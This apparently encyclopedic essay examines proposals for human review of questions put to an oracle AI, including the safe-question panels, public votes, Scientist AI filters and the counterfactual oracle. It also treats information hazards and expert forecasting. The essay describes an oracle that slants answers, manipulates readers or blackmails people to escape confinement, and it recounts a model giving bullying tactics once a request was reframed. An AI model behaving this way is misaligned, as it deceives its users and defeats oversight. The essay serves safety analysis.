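# Committee approval of questions put to a powerful question-answering AI

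## Question-answering AI and why its questions might need approval

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It doesn't operate machinery, move money or send messages on its own. People read its answers and decide what to do. Some writers want a panel of people to approve each question before the oracle receives it, as an additional safeguard. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, would allow only "safe questions", which a human could answer without the AI's help, given time. A question by itself changes very little, so the case for approving questions has to rest mainly on the effects the answers can have.

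### Where the idea came from

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on an online forum where much of this debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. The idea was already in circulation when Bostrom (2005) explained its appeal in *Re: Passive AI*, an email to a mailing list on advanced AI. The rival plan at the time was an AI that would remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom suspected that an oracle's goal would be much easier to write down. He gave the example of an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask for drugs to cure cancer, or ask about the consequences of an action before taking it. He did not commit himself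 to the plan, and wrote in the same email that "preferred option" might be too strong a description of his view.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) wrote the first long treatment in a journal, *Thinking inside the box*. They reviewed the available methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later discussed the oracle alongside the "genie", which carries out commands, and the "sovereign", which pursues open-ended aims of its own. Katja Grace (2014) summarized that chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. Her summary includes Bostrom's point that narrow oracles, such as pocket calculators, already exist. It also includes his point that anyone able to build a good general oracle can probably build a generally capable AI of another kind, so the builders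 have to keep choosing to restrict their AI to answering questions.

The hope that a question-answering AI would be safe rested mainly on its simpler goal and on people having time to review its plans and reject them before anyone acted on them.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, disputed the first of these. People who propose oracles often suppose that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it needs them to decide how to think, because it has to gather information, choose ways of attacking a problem and pick one reply from an enormous number of possible ones. He argued that a search powerful enough to do this well is dangerous if it does not share human values, and that nothing in the design ensures that the oracle will weigh the consequences of its answer or warn the person who asked. He thought an oracle was possible, but that building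 one that behaves as its advocates picture it would take much of the work they hoped to skip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models, saying that a question-answering model that interacts with a lasting world is already an agent whose actions consist of text.

### How an answer can do harm

The most obvious danger is that someone will use the oracle to do harm, even if it works as intended. Bostrom's email gives the example of a terrorist who wants to know the best way to destroy the world, and a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay imagined someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked. Bostrom concluded that the right to ask "would obviously have to be limited", and added that whoever held that right would be very powerful. Michael Wilson, whom Bostrom was answering, called it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle generally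 available, or even to let its existence be known, though he thought that sufficiently careful researchers working in secret could use one to reduce risk overall.

An answer can also be dangerous in the hands of people who never asked for it. For example, a physician may ask about a pathogen in good faith, and a careless colleague may pass the answer on. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or may spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information can also cause harm, but the definition doesn't cover it. By this definition, an oracle that answers more questions correctly has more hazardous information to give out.

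Bostrom's paper describes many types of these hazards, two of which are directly relevant to what a reviewer would have to notice. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. His examples include using a fission reaction to make a bomb and growing bacteria along a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea, and sometimes showing that something can be done is enough to start others working on it. An oracle could therefore create an idea hazard just by answering "yes" to a question.

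The remaining danger is that the oracle may slant its answers to steer the people who read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle's physical confinement is perfect. Even then, the oracle can affect the world through what it tells people. If it gains from having more control, it has a reason to flatter, bribe or blackmail people into releasing it, or to give answers whose long-run effects lead to its release.

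An oracle can slant its answers even if it has no wish to escape. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that once somebody acts on an oracle's forecast, the forecast helps cause what it describes. If several forecasts would each come true when announced, an oracle scored on accuracy can pick whichever suits it. *From AGI to ASI* adds that an oracle built only to reduce its own errors would gain from nudging its users towards questions with more predictable answers. If that is correct, a committee could not assume that the questions it reviewed were free of the oracle's influence.

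Armstrong and O'Rourke offered two designs meant to remove the motive or the means. In the "counterfactual oracle", a random event E occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see how the quantity in question, F, turns out, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do see the answer, the oracle gets no reward at all. Its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, S is a scoring rule that pays best for an honest estimate, and I_E equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it does not. The best policy for such an oracle is to report the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the report, and manipulating readers earns it nothing.

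They tested the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, therefore earned 7.8. For that company, the only published forecast that would come true is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when forecasts were hidden and stayed above zero when they were published, as expected from the design. Removing the incentive therefore means that readers get an answer about a slightly different world, one in which the answer stayed hidden. The design also limits what people can usefully ask. A question about whether a treatment works gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.

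Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a short list of replies that its keepers believe to be safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". This is a defence against persuasion, but it does little against an idea hazard, which can fit in one word. They also point out that replies which are safe singly may be dangerous together. Two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer could together deliver a message that neither could send alone. Reviewers who clear questions one at a time would face a similar problem.

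The most ambitious recent work tries to train an oracle that never acquires a stake in the outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a fixed body of evidence and treats most texts as claims somebody made rather than as facts. The effects of its released answers never feed back into its training. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The guarantee expressly excludes people using an honest predictor for harmful ends. Even if the method fully succeeded, people could still ask questions with malicious intent, and true answers could still be hazardous. These are the dangers that a panel reading questions has the best chance of catching. The panel is poorly placed to catch slanted answers, because even the most innocent question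 can receive one.

### Predictions and problems

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the questions people might ask into predictions ("what would happen if we did this?") and problems ("how can we achieve this?"). They judged problems riskier. Someone who asks for a prediction has already chosen the action, whereas someone who poses a problem names only the goal and leaves the AI to find the means. The AI's plan may achieve that goal but have other effects that nobody thought to rule out.

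Wilson wrote in 2005 that asking an oracle for any kind of plan lets it optimise reality with the asker as its intermediary. The person who was supposed to stand between the system's advice and any action ends up carrying out the system's plan. Bostrom's examples include both problems, such as a request for a cancer drug, and predictions, such as a request to know what would follow from some step.

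The division gives a reviewer a rough but unreliable first test. Predictions can fulfil themselves, as the invented companies show. A patient asker can also build a plan from predictions by asking about one possible action after another and keeping the best. The person then does the searching, which is slower but lets them see each step. Questions are also easy to reword. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example with the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to help a user plan remarks that would make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to fear such treatment and want to prepare for it, the model listed tactics with sample remarks that would be just as useful to a bully.

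### Reviewing the question, the answer or the asker

People could intervene at several points. In question review, they decide whether anyone may ask a question, before the oracle receives it. In answer review, they decide whether the oracle's answer may be released or used. In asker vetting, they decide who may consult the oracle, regardless of what they ask.

People who review answers can see exactly what the oracle said, but by then the dangerous information exists and they have read it. If the oracle slants its replies, they are also the first people exposed to the slant. People who review questions avoid that exposure but have to guess what the answer will contain. In a design by Bengio and colleagues, the system reviews its own answers. Its predictor estimates how much more likely a specified harm becomes if the system gives an answer than if it stays silent, and the system withholds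 the answer if the increase is above a set threshold.

A theoretical argument for vetting comes from Mattsson and colleagues, who model an attacker and a defender who can both read the advice of a far more capable AI. They prove that if this advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it always lets the attacker work out his too. Finding a best strategy from scratch may be too hard for either player, but once the attacker knows the defender's, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations. The theorem covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it assumes an attacker at least as able as the defender. Under those conditions, an AI that cannot tell the two apart has to give up some helpfulness or accept the harm. Screening users in advance is one way out, and Mattsson and colleagues note that developers already do it for some of their most capable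 models. They add that an attacker can get around screening by behaving like a defender for as long as the expected advice is worth the trouble.

Withholding some answers can help the defender even when both she and the attacker read every answer the AI gives. In another of their games, the world is in one of four equally likely states. Knowing the state lets the defender win outright in two of them and lets the attacker win outright in the other two. If the AI always reveals the state, the defender wins half the stakes on average, which is no better than she does with no advice. If it reveals only the two states that favour her, she wins three quarters on average.

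But a refusal can reveal information. Mattsson and colleagues construct a case in which the AI announces the defender's strength whenever she is strong, so the attacker learns to infer from silence that she is weak, and the defender ends up worse off than if the AI had never existed. Bostrom similarly observed in his paper on information hazards that clumsy attempts to suppress secrets often backfire, because an enemy who notices that something is being hidden has reason to think it worth having. If a committee's refusals became known, they would show others which topics are promising to investigate.

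Today's leading systems differ from the imagined oracle in two large ways. First, they carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that work alone on complex tasks for hours or even days, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the models can work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. Second, more than a billion people use such systems, and they ask too many questions for any panel to read one by one.

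Developers have nonetheless begun to vet askers and screen questions. In April 2026, OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models would do in cybersecurity to verifying who could use the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic screens questions with software rather than a committee. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which check each prompt to Claude Fable 5 and flag requests on subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Some flagged requests go to a weaker model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports the company's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own responses. Anthropic also acknowledged that the filters might at first block some harmless requests.

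## The proposals for expert review, and what the reviewers would decide

Software filters like Anthropic's apply rules that a company's staff wrote in advance. Writers who would prefer that people decide have published only short sketches of how this would work. Five proposals give people some part of the decision, but only two have them judge individual questions: Yampolskiy's panel of experts, and a public vote suggested by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. In the other three, people approve research projects, decide who may use a model without safeguards, or set a limit on risk that software then applies.

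### Questions with a few fixed answers

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated the oracle as a computer security problem. He wanted to confine an AI so that it could exchange information with the outside world only when the people in charge authorised it. Every answer is such an exchange, so he limited both the questions and the answers. People would ask only safe questions, and a group of experts could first check whether a question was safe. The oracle would reply by choosing from options that people had prepared, which would leave it little room to hide a message.

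In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. She asks the oracle which to try first.

Suppose exactly one of the cures works and she can test only one at a time. If she picks at random, she is equally likely to have a working cure after three years or six, an average of 4.5. If the oracle names the right one, she has it after three, so a single bit saves 1.5 years on average. A dishonest reply would send her to the wrong cure first and delay her by 1.5 years compared with the average for a random pick, but she would still end up with a cure she had devised herself. Yampolskiy considered the question safe because the oracle could affect only how soon she had a cure.

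The saving grows quickly with the number of options. If one of n candidates works and each takes t years to test, trying them in random order takes

t(n + 1)/2

years on average. A correct tip saves t(n − 1)/2 years, and the oracle needs log₂ n bits to give it. With eight candidates at three years each, three bits save 10.5 years. The saving shrinks if the scientist already has a good guess. If she thinks one of two cures is 80% likely to be the right one, she will test it first anyway, and a correct tip saves her about seven months on average.

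Much depends on the assumption that only one cure works. If each cure had an independent 50% chance of working, both would work a quarter of the time. In those cases, the scientist would have little reason to test the other cure once the oracle's choice had worked, so the oracle would decide which one patients took. A hostile oracle could pick the one with a side effect that appears only after ten years. Reviewers would have to ask whether they would accept any of the options on the list, and they would probably need a pharmacologist to answer that.

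Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the reviewers as trained AI safety engineers who know the AI's design, the environment that confines it and the latest work on machine ethics. This training doesn't cover medicine or what people might do with an answer, so the panel might not include anyone with expertise in either. If a poisoner asked about two candidate nerve agents instead of the two cures, the question would still have fixed options, a one-bit reply and an answer that the poisoner could reach alone. It would be safe by Yampolskiy's standard, even though the answer would save the poisoner 1.5 years. He designed the standard to protect people from an AI that is trying to escape. A panel that also had to prevent misuse would need another standard and other experts.

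The joint paper words the standard differently from Yampolskiy's own. A question qualifies if the options already exist and a human could verify the answer, rather than find it, without the AI's help. This makes no difference for the cancer question, because the scientist finds the working cure and verifies it in the same trial. But verifying an answer can be far easier than finding one. Someone trying to break into a server can check a proposed password in a second, but if the password is twelve random lower-case letters, trying all 26¹² possibilities at a million a second would take about 3,000 years. Reviewers would have good grounds to refuse this question if they asked whether a human could find the answer. If they asked only whether a human could verify it, they would need another rule to refuse it, such as a limit on the length of the reply, which here would be about 56 bits.

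One reader on an online forum doubted that anyone could construct a safe question for a nontrivial case. The reader also asked what would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to gradually loosen the restrictions.

An oracle that only ranks the options people give it could still be useful. Laboratories often have more candidates than they can test, mining companies have to decide where to drill first, and engineers have to decide which of several possible faults to look for. A good ranking can save years in such cases. However, the oracle can't add options of its own, and new options are a large part of what people would want from a machine cleverer than they are.

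That is also why the worry that the limits on questions will loosen is harder to answer. A scientist whose oracle has picked the right drug out of eight will want to ask why it works, and then whether a better one exists, even if the AI does nothing to manipulate her. At most, a narrow written rule means that somebody has to propose changing it, which gives other people a chance to object.

Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that expert review "will not guarantee safety", because an AI more intelligent than its reviewers can outwit them. They thought review would reduce the risk while AI remained below the human level, but they considered any form of confinement a stopgap. They preferred an AI with goals that made it want to cooperate.

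### A list put to a public vote

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested choosing the questions much earlier. A list would be published before anyone designs the oracle and put to a public vote requiring 90% approval. They preferred specific questions with answers that people could check and consequences they could reverse. They also wanted to consider how much social disruption an answer might cause.

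People who vote before the oracle exists don't yet know who will control it, so they have less reason to favour questions that would serve its owner. Publishing the list lets outsiders notice if the operators ask something that is not on it.

Two made-up questions show how the preferences would work. "Which of these 40 existing drugs slows this disease in mice?" is specific, a laboratory can check the answer, and doctors can stop giving a drug that turns out badly. "How should we reform the economy?" fits every preference poorly. The results would take decades to appear, nobody could be sure what had caused them, and a country could not easily reverse the reforms. The question also leaves the choice of means to the oracle.

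Disruption is harder to judge, because some of the most valuable answers would cause a lot of it. A cheap way of making fuel from seawater would end energy shortages but ruin countries that depend on selling oil. Voters would have to weigh those effects before they knew whether any such method existed.

A fixed list also rules out follow-up questions, a serious drawback because people often learn what to ask next from the last answer. It would also omit questions about unforeseen events. Nobody voting in 2012, for example, could have approved a question about the virus that causes Covid-19. The operators would need some way of adding questions later, and whoever ran that procedure would in effect be the review panel. The operators would also need to decide whether to keep a rule that lets little more than a tenth of the voters block a question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom left the design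 of institutions outside the scope of their paper, so they did not settle who would draft the list, who could vote, and who would stop an operator from ignoring the result.

### Permission for projects and for users

Yampolskiy and Fox also proposed review boards for AI research, modeled on the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. A researcher would submit a proposal, and specialists in AI with some training in its ethics would decide which of two classes it belonged to. Work on narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. If a project might lead to an AI with general abilities, the board could require supervision, limit its funding, or ban part or all of it. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to encourage research on safety measures for general AI, as long as its risks were not out of proportion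 to its benefits.

Yampolskiy and Fox argued from history that such boards can work. University boards have overseen medical and social research since the 1970s, and they believe these boards have managed to regulate experiments despite criticism and weak formal powers. They also cite the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for moving DNA between species and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists have largely followed those rules, they say, even though breaking them could have given someone a competitive edge. Both examples involve work that needs a laboratory and usually a grant, which an institution can withhold, but someone who already has access to a finished oracle needs neither to ask it a question.

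The boards would also have to decide which systems count as narrow AI. Asked about this in an online discussion, Yampolskiy answered that a system is specific to one domain if nobody can switch it to another without redesigning it. The chess computer Deep Blue can't learn to sort mail, however often someone demonstrates the task, whereas an average person can learn to cook, drive or look after children. By this test, the leading language models of 2026 are general, and a board that followed it would have had to restrict all of them. Asked whether it was too soon to set up boards, Yampolskiy replied that it would be too late once everybody could see how to build a general AI.

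A board of this kind can stop an oracle from being built, but it does little to help decide what to ask one, because its members would know the design and the stated purpose but not the questions, most of which nobody would have thought of yet.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) propose that several parties would have to give permission before anyone could use an existing model without guardrails, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The developer would also log what happened. They worry that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and that a model without guardrails would be especially useful to it. Developers may still have legitimate reasons to use such a model, for example to test what it is capable of.

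These reviewers would judge who wants access and why, so if they granted access for a month, the user could ask thousands of questions that no reviewer had seen. The log partly makes up for this, because auditors can later compare the questions with the user's stated purpose. It can also deter a user who expects someone independent to read it, but auditors would find any misuse only after the user had the answers.

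### A limit on risk, applied by software

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called "Scientist AI" and leave the choice of questions to its users. One part produces theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A person or another AI can ask it to justify any step of an explanation in more detail.

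In the Scientist AI proposal, as in Bengio's 2026 design, software does the reviewing. Another copy of the system would withhold a prediction if releasing it would influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, for instance by swaying an election. Scientist AI could also screen the actions of other AI systems, allowing or blocking each one according to "our risk tolerances".

People still have to write the guidelines and choose the tolerances, and a committee could do that. Its members would decide once how much risk was acceptable and would never read the questions. They would have to limit the total risk from all the answers and derive the limit for each answer from that, because a limit that sounds strict for a single answer can be reckless for a service with many users. Suppose they allowed any answer with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If the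 system gave a million answers a day, each just under the limit, the expected number of disasters would be nearly one a day.

This design avoids the delay of having people read every question, but it depends on how well the software estimates harms, including harms that have never happened and for which there is little data. Bengio and colleagues would train the system to judge how far to trust its own outputs, so that it could be more cautious where it knows less. A committee with no independent way to check the estimates would not know how much risk its chosen threshold allowed.

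### How the procedures differ

| Proposal | Who submits what | Who decides | Standard | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe questions (2012) | A user submits a question with fixed options | AI safety engineers | A human could answer it unaided | None given | The oracle picks an option, or nobody asks |
| Published list (2012) | Drafters, not specified, publish questions before the oracle exists | The public | Checkable, reversible, specific, not too disruptive | Nine-tenths approval | The question may go to the oracle |
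| AI research boards | A researcher submits a project | AI experts with ethics training | Narrow or potentially general AI | None given | Approval, supervision, funding limits or a ban |
| Scientist AI (2025) | A user asks any question | Software, within limits that people set | Estimated harm and ethical guidelines | A risk threshold | The system releases or withholds the answer |
| Multi-party permission (2025) | A user asks for access to a model without guardrails | Several parties | A legitimate need | More than one party must agree | Access, with a log |

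Yampolskiy gave no voting rule for his expert panel or for the research boards. If only four of five reviewers think a question is safe, the oracle receives it under majority voting but not under a unanimity rule. The experts in his proposals all specialise in AI. Only the public vote includes the people whose lives an answer might change, and they are the most likely to object to an answer that is true and useful but unwelcome.

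### Which mathematics problems to give an AI

In September 2026 mathematicians began to argue in public about whether companies should put certain questions to AI, though they did not expect the answers to injure anyone. OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

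Three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

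The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using the problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A human solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until a graduate student could learn them from a textbook. An AI can solve the problem without any of this happening, and the medallists fear that producing true-or-false results in bulk "could destroy fertile ground". Mathematicians also give problems to students to develop their skills. In the declaration, the medallists complain of rushed announcements that leave no time to cite earlier work properly, and they call for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society. The declaration doesn't propose a procedure for deciding which problems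 an AI may attempt.

More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week, but some prominent mathematicians refused. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but rejected the letter's ranking of goals. Some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while for others it is the other way round. He did not want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

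Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected the objections to seem less convincing over time. He wrote that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody regrets that satellites now do it for us. If celebrated problems prove easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery too. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed that understanding matters more than results but pointed out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He found it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for producing output efficiently.

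A review panel would have had trouble with these questions. Under Yampolskiy's standard, his engineers would have had little reason to refuse the Navier–Stokes problem. Somebody could ask an oracle the yes-or-no question of whether the equations always have smooth solutions, and mathematicians might have settled it themselves in time. But the one-bit answer he considered safest is the kind the medallists value least, because it comes with no ideas to study. A long proof would be more useful to them, and it would also give a hostile AI more room to influence its readers.

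The question meets some of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's preferences but not others. It is specific, and a computer can check a formal proof. It is not reversible, since nobody can make a solved problem open again. Their concern about disruption comes closest to the medallists' complaint, but whether the reviewers should refuse on that ground depends on whose view of mathematics they share. Gowers, Nguyen and the medallists largely agree on what the AI can do but disagree about what mathematics is for, and technical expertise in AI would not help a panel settle that disagreement.

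The harm is also cumulative. Solving one more problem does little damage to the training of students or the exchange of ideas, but solving several hundred in a month might do a lot. Reviewers who judged each problem separately could reasonably approve every one and still bring about the outcome the medallists fear. To prevent it, they would need to limit the total number of problems or reserve whole areas of mathematics for people.

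OpenAI approached several people about an external advisory board, and with its agreement they instead formed an independent advisory group on mathematics, AGMAI. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine unpaid members, among them Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. The group publishes its recommendations but cannot make decisions at any company. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, acknowledged that companies could simply ignore the group and that nine people could not represent the full range of mathematicians' opinions. He joined partly because he thought it would be hypocritical to demand that companies address the problem and then refuse to talk to them.

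AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that the wider scientific community can't use. The request is general and includes no procedure for approving particular problems. Most of the document deals with what should happen after an AI produces a result. When nobody understands a proof, the company should cite related work, have the proof written up in a conventional style and, as far as possible, produce a version that a computer can check. It should also deposit the results in a repository that no AI company controls and help pay for the work of understanding them.

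The group also wants companies to disclose, for each result, the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. Outsiders could then see what the company had asked and why. This record would resemble the logs that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want, except that the public could read it.

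OpenAI took some of the group's advice on releasing answers. It published a large set of results on 6 October, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credited the group's recommendations. The company put the papers in its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the next release, on 26 October, for which the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the new results and advise on how to publish them. That release included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models had found the proof on 18 October, 19 days after the group asked companies to stop.

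## What reviewers can know before the answer exists

Before the oracle receives a question, reviewers can read the wording, find out who is asking and consider the reason they give. Specialists on the panel will also know the state of the field, including which results have been published and which ones researchers expect to be true. Reviewers don't know what the oracle will answer, who will use the answer later, or what it will add to the answers the oracle has already given.

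Reviewers can't rely much on a stated purpose, because it is easy to invent. The asker's identity is harder to fake, but reviewers learn more from it about the person's intentions than about the answer. Honest immunologists can receive dangerous answers as easily as dishonest ones can. Reviewers of laboratory research face the same difficulty. In the most famous case, a project to make mice infertile produced a deadlier mousepox virus.

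In symbols, let q be the question, c everything the reviewers know about its context, and A the unknown answer. Let H(a) be the harm to expect if people receive a particular answer a. Question review has to work from

E[H(A) | q, c],

which is the average harm over all the answers the oracle might give, weighted by how likely each one is. Answer review works from H(a) for the answer the oracle actually gave. That removes the uncertainty about what the oracle will say, but H(a) is still a forecast, because nobody yet knows what people will do with the answer.

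### Five dangerous answers in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each ask an oracle to design an enzyme that breaks down some pollutant. Five of the enzymes would also destroy human tissue, but nothing in the wording of the questions shows which five. The panel can approve every question and make five false approvals (questions it should have refused), or refuse every question and make 995 false refusals (harmless questions it blocked). Refusing half at random would, on average, let through 2.5 dangerous questions and block 497.5 harmless ones. Longer meetings or more reviewers wouldn't help, because nobody has any information that separates the five from the rest.

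If each harmless answer is worth b and each dangerous one does harm h, approving everything yields 995b − 5h, which is better than refusing everything only if h is less than 199b. Reviewers who saw the answers and could recognise the five dangerous enzymes would secure the full 995b, however large h was.

Real questions usually contain some clues to their answers, so a real panel should do better than this one. How much better depends on how well its members can guess those answers.

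### Experts as forecasters

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), the economists DellaVigna and Pope measured how well experts foresee the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 people did a simple task online, with instructions that tried to motivate them in 18 ways, such as paying them according to how much they did or comparing them with their peers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results for three of these methods and asked them to forecast the average score for the other 15. The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores, where 1 would be perfect, and missed them by about 5%. Individual experts missed by about 8%, and the group's average was more accurate than 96% of its members. Averaging just five forecasts greatly improved accuracy.

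Eminent experts did not forecast better in this study. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and researchers who had written about a treatment forecast its results no better than those who had not. Online workers with no training guessed the scores less accurately than the experts but ranked the treatments just as well. Accuracy on one forecast did predict accuracy on another, especially among non-experts. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better, so they would probably have chosen a panel on the wrong grounds.

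DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found much the same in a larger study, *Forecasting Social Science*, which analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on a forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* uses forecasts from 863 academic experts to measure how well they did at an easier task, predicting which of two policies would have the larger effect. Individuals were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and the average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time.

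AI systems can now make such forecasts too. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments (*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, 2026). An earlier version of the paper with slightly different data, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Vivalt gave newer models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended (*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, 2026). The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation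 is the usual measure of how much people differ on the outcome). Predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a typical error of 0.082.

These results support having several reviewers, choosing them by testing them on old questions, and distrusting the most confident ones. They don't show that a panel could find the five enzymes. Averaging works by cancelling errors made in different directions, so it can't correct for a danger that every reviewer misses. The researchers also told the forecasters which outcome to predict, whereas a reviewer has to think of the possible harm before estimating its probability. Someone asking for an enzyme to clean up a river, for example, won't mention its effects on human tissue.

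Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare cases. Vivalt found that a few papers accounted for much of the models' error, and a panel worried about disasters would care mostly about cases like those. When dangerous questions are rare, even good reviewers block many harmless ones for each dangerous one they stop. Suppose reviewers could spot 90% of dangerous questions and clear 90% of harmless ones. Among the 1,000 enzyme questions, they would stop 4.5 dangerous ones on average and block 99.5 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless questions for each dangerous one. With b and h as before, review this accurate is better than approving everything if h is more than about 22b, and better than refusing everything if h is less than 1,791b. If h is higher than that, the panel should still refuse every question. None of the forecasting studies suggests that people can judge questions this accurately.

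### An algorithm that experts did not expect

Most of those experiments tested ordinary treatments with modest effects. The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 gives some idea of how well experts can predict the answers of an AI that is better than they are at finding answers.

One result is OpenAI's algorithm for multiplication. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, or a trillion for numbers with a million digits. Mathematicians have been finding faster methods since the 1960s. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that a method taking about n log n steps was possible, which for a million digits is roughly 20 million times some constant. Harvey and van der Hoeven presented such a method in 2021, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most experts believed that nobody could improve on it, but OpenAI's algorithm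 takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a positive number that was 2^−182 in the initial paper. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) wrote of the company's other astonishing results that "most of them were at least supposed to be true", whereas this one was not.

The discovery did no harm. If the constants stayed the same, it would save far less than one step on numbers with a million digits, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for it. A panel considering the question in September 2026 would have been right to approve it. But its members would probably have thought the question safe partly because they wrongly expected the search to fail.

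The same release also settled a problem in quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him with "extreme confidence" that it was 2.

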